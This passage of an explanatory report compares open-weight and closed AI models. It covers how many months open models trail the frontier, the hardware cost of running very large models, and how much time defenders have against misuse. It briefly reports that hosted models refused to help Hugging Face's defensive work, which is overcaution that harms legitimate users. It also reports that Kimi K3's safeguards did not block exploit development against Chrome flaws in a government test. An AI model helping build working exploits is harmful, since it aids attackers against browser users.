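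The estimate for gaming cards uses data up to August 2025, so it is over a year old. For example, EXAONE 4.0 32B, a model from the Korean company LG, answered 74% of a set of doctoral-level science questions correctly in July 2025, seven months after OpenAI's o1 reached 75%. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular tests, so the lag in everyday use may be somewhat longer. Epoch AI measured what people can run at home, but the same card can also retrain a model of this size with 4-bit LoRA.

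AISI's estimate is the most relevant to a specific danger. It also shows the fastest change, since the lag on the same kind of tests was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI warns that the shorter lag gives defenders less time to prepare, according to The Decoder, a technology news site.

Harder tests can give different results. AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested Kimi K3, whose general ability had alarmed American companies, on 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs from websites. They measured how far a model got towards a working attack. The Decoder reported that the leading American models averaged 76.2%, and that Kimi K3 was far behind them but ahead of GLM-5.2. Kimi K3's safeguards did not block the work.

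Whether four to seven months is enough depends on the defence. A software company with a strong model to find flaws can fix many of them in that time, but four months is far too short for the biological defences that Amodei expects to take years. Work on those would have to start before any model had the ability. Tse and colleagues mention one such measure, requiring DNA synthesis companies to screen orders for dangerous sequences.

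Defenders also lose the head start if hosted models refuse to help them, as happened to Hugging Face. A closed-model developer that wants to slow open release would have a better case if it gave hospitals and security teams early access to its models.

### Models too large for a home PC

The open models with the shortest lag are usually very large. Inkling, which Thinking Machines released in July 2026, has 975 billion weights, 41 billion of them active for each token (Willison, 2026, *Inkling*). At 4 bits each, the weights take about 488 GB, which would nearly fill the memory of sixteen RTX 5090s. At Epoch AI's price of just under $2,500 each, the cards would cost about $40,000, not counting the machines to hold them. Even Inkling-Small, a planned version with 276 billion weights, would need five cards.

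Moving most of Inkling's weights to main memory would reduce the number of cards needed, but 488 GB is still nearly twice what a consumer PC can hold.

Tse and colleagues conclude that misuse of the largest open models is concentrated among well-resourced actors, because running and retraining these models takes a lot of computing power and expertise. Their conclusion holds for owning the hardware but much less for renting it, given the earlier estimate of $140 for a LoRA run on a trillion-weight model. Someone who can't manage such a run can still pay to use a modified model on another person's server.
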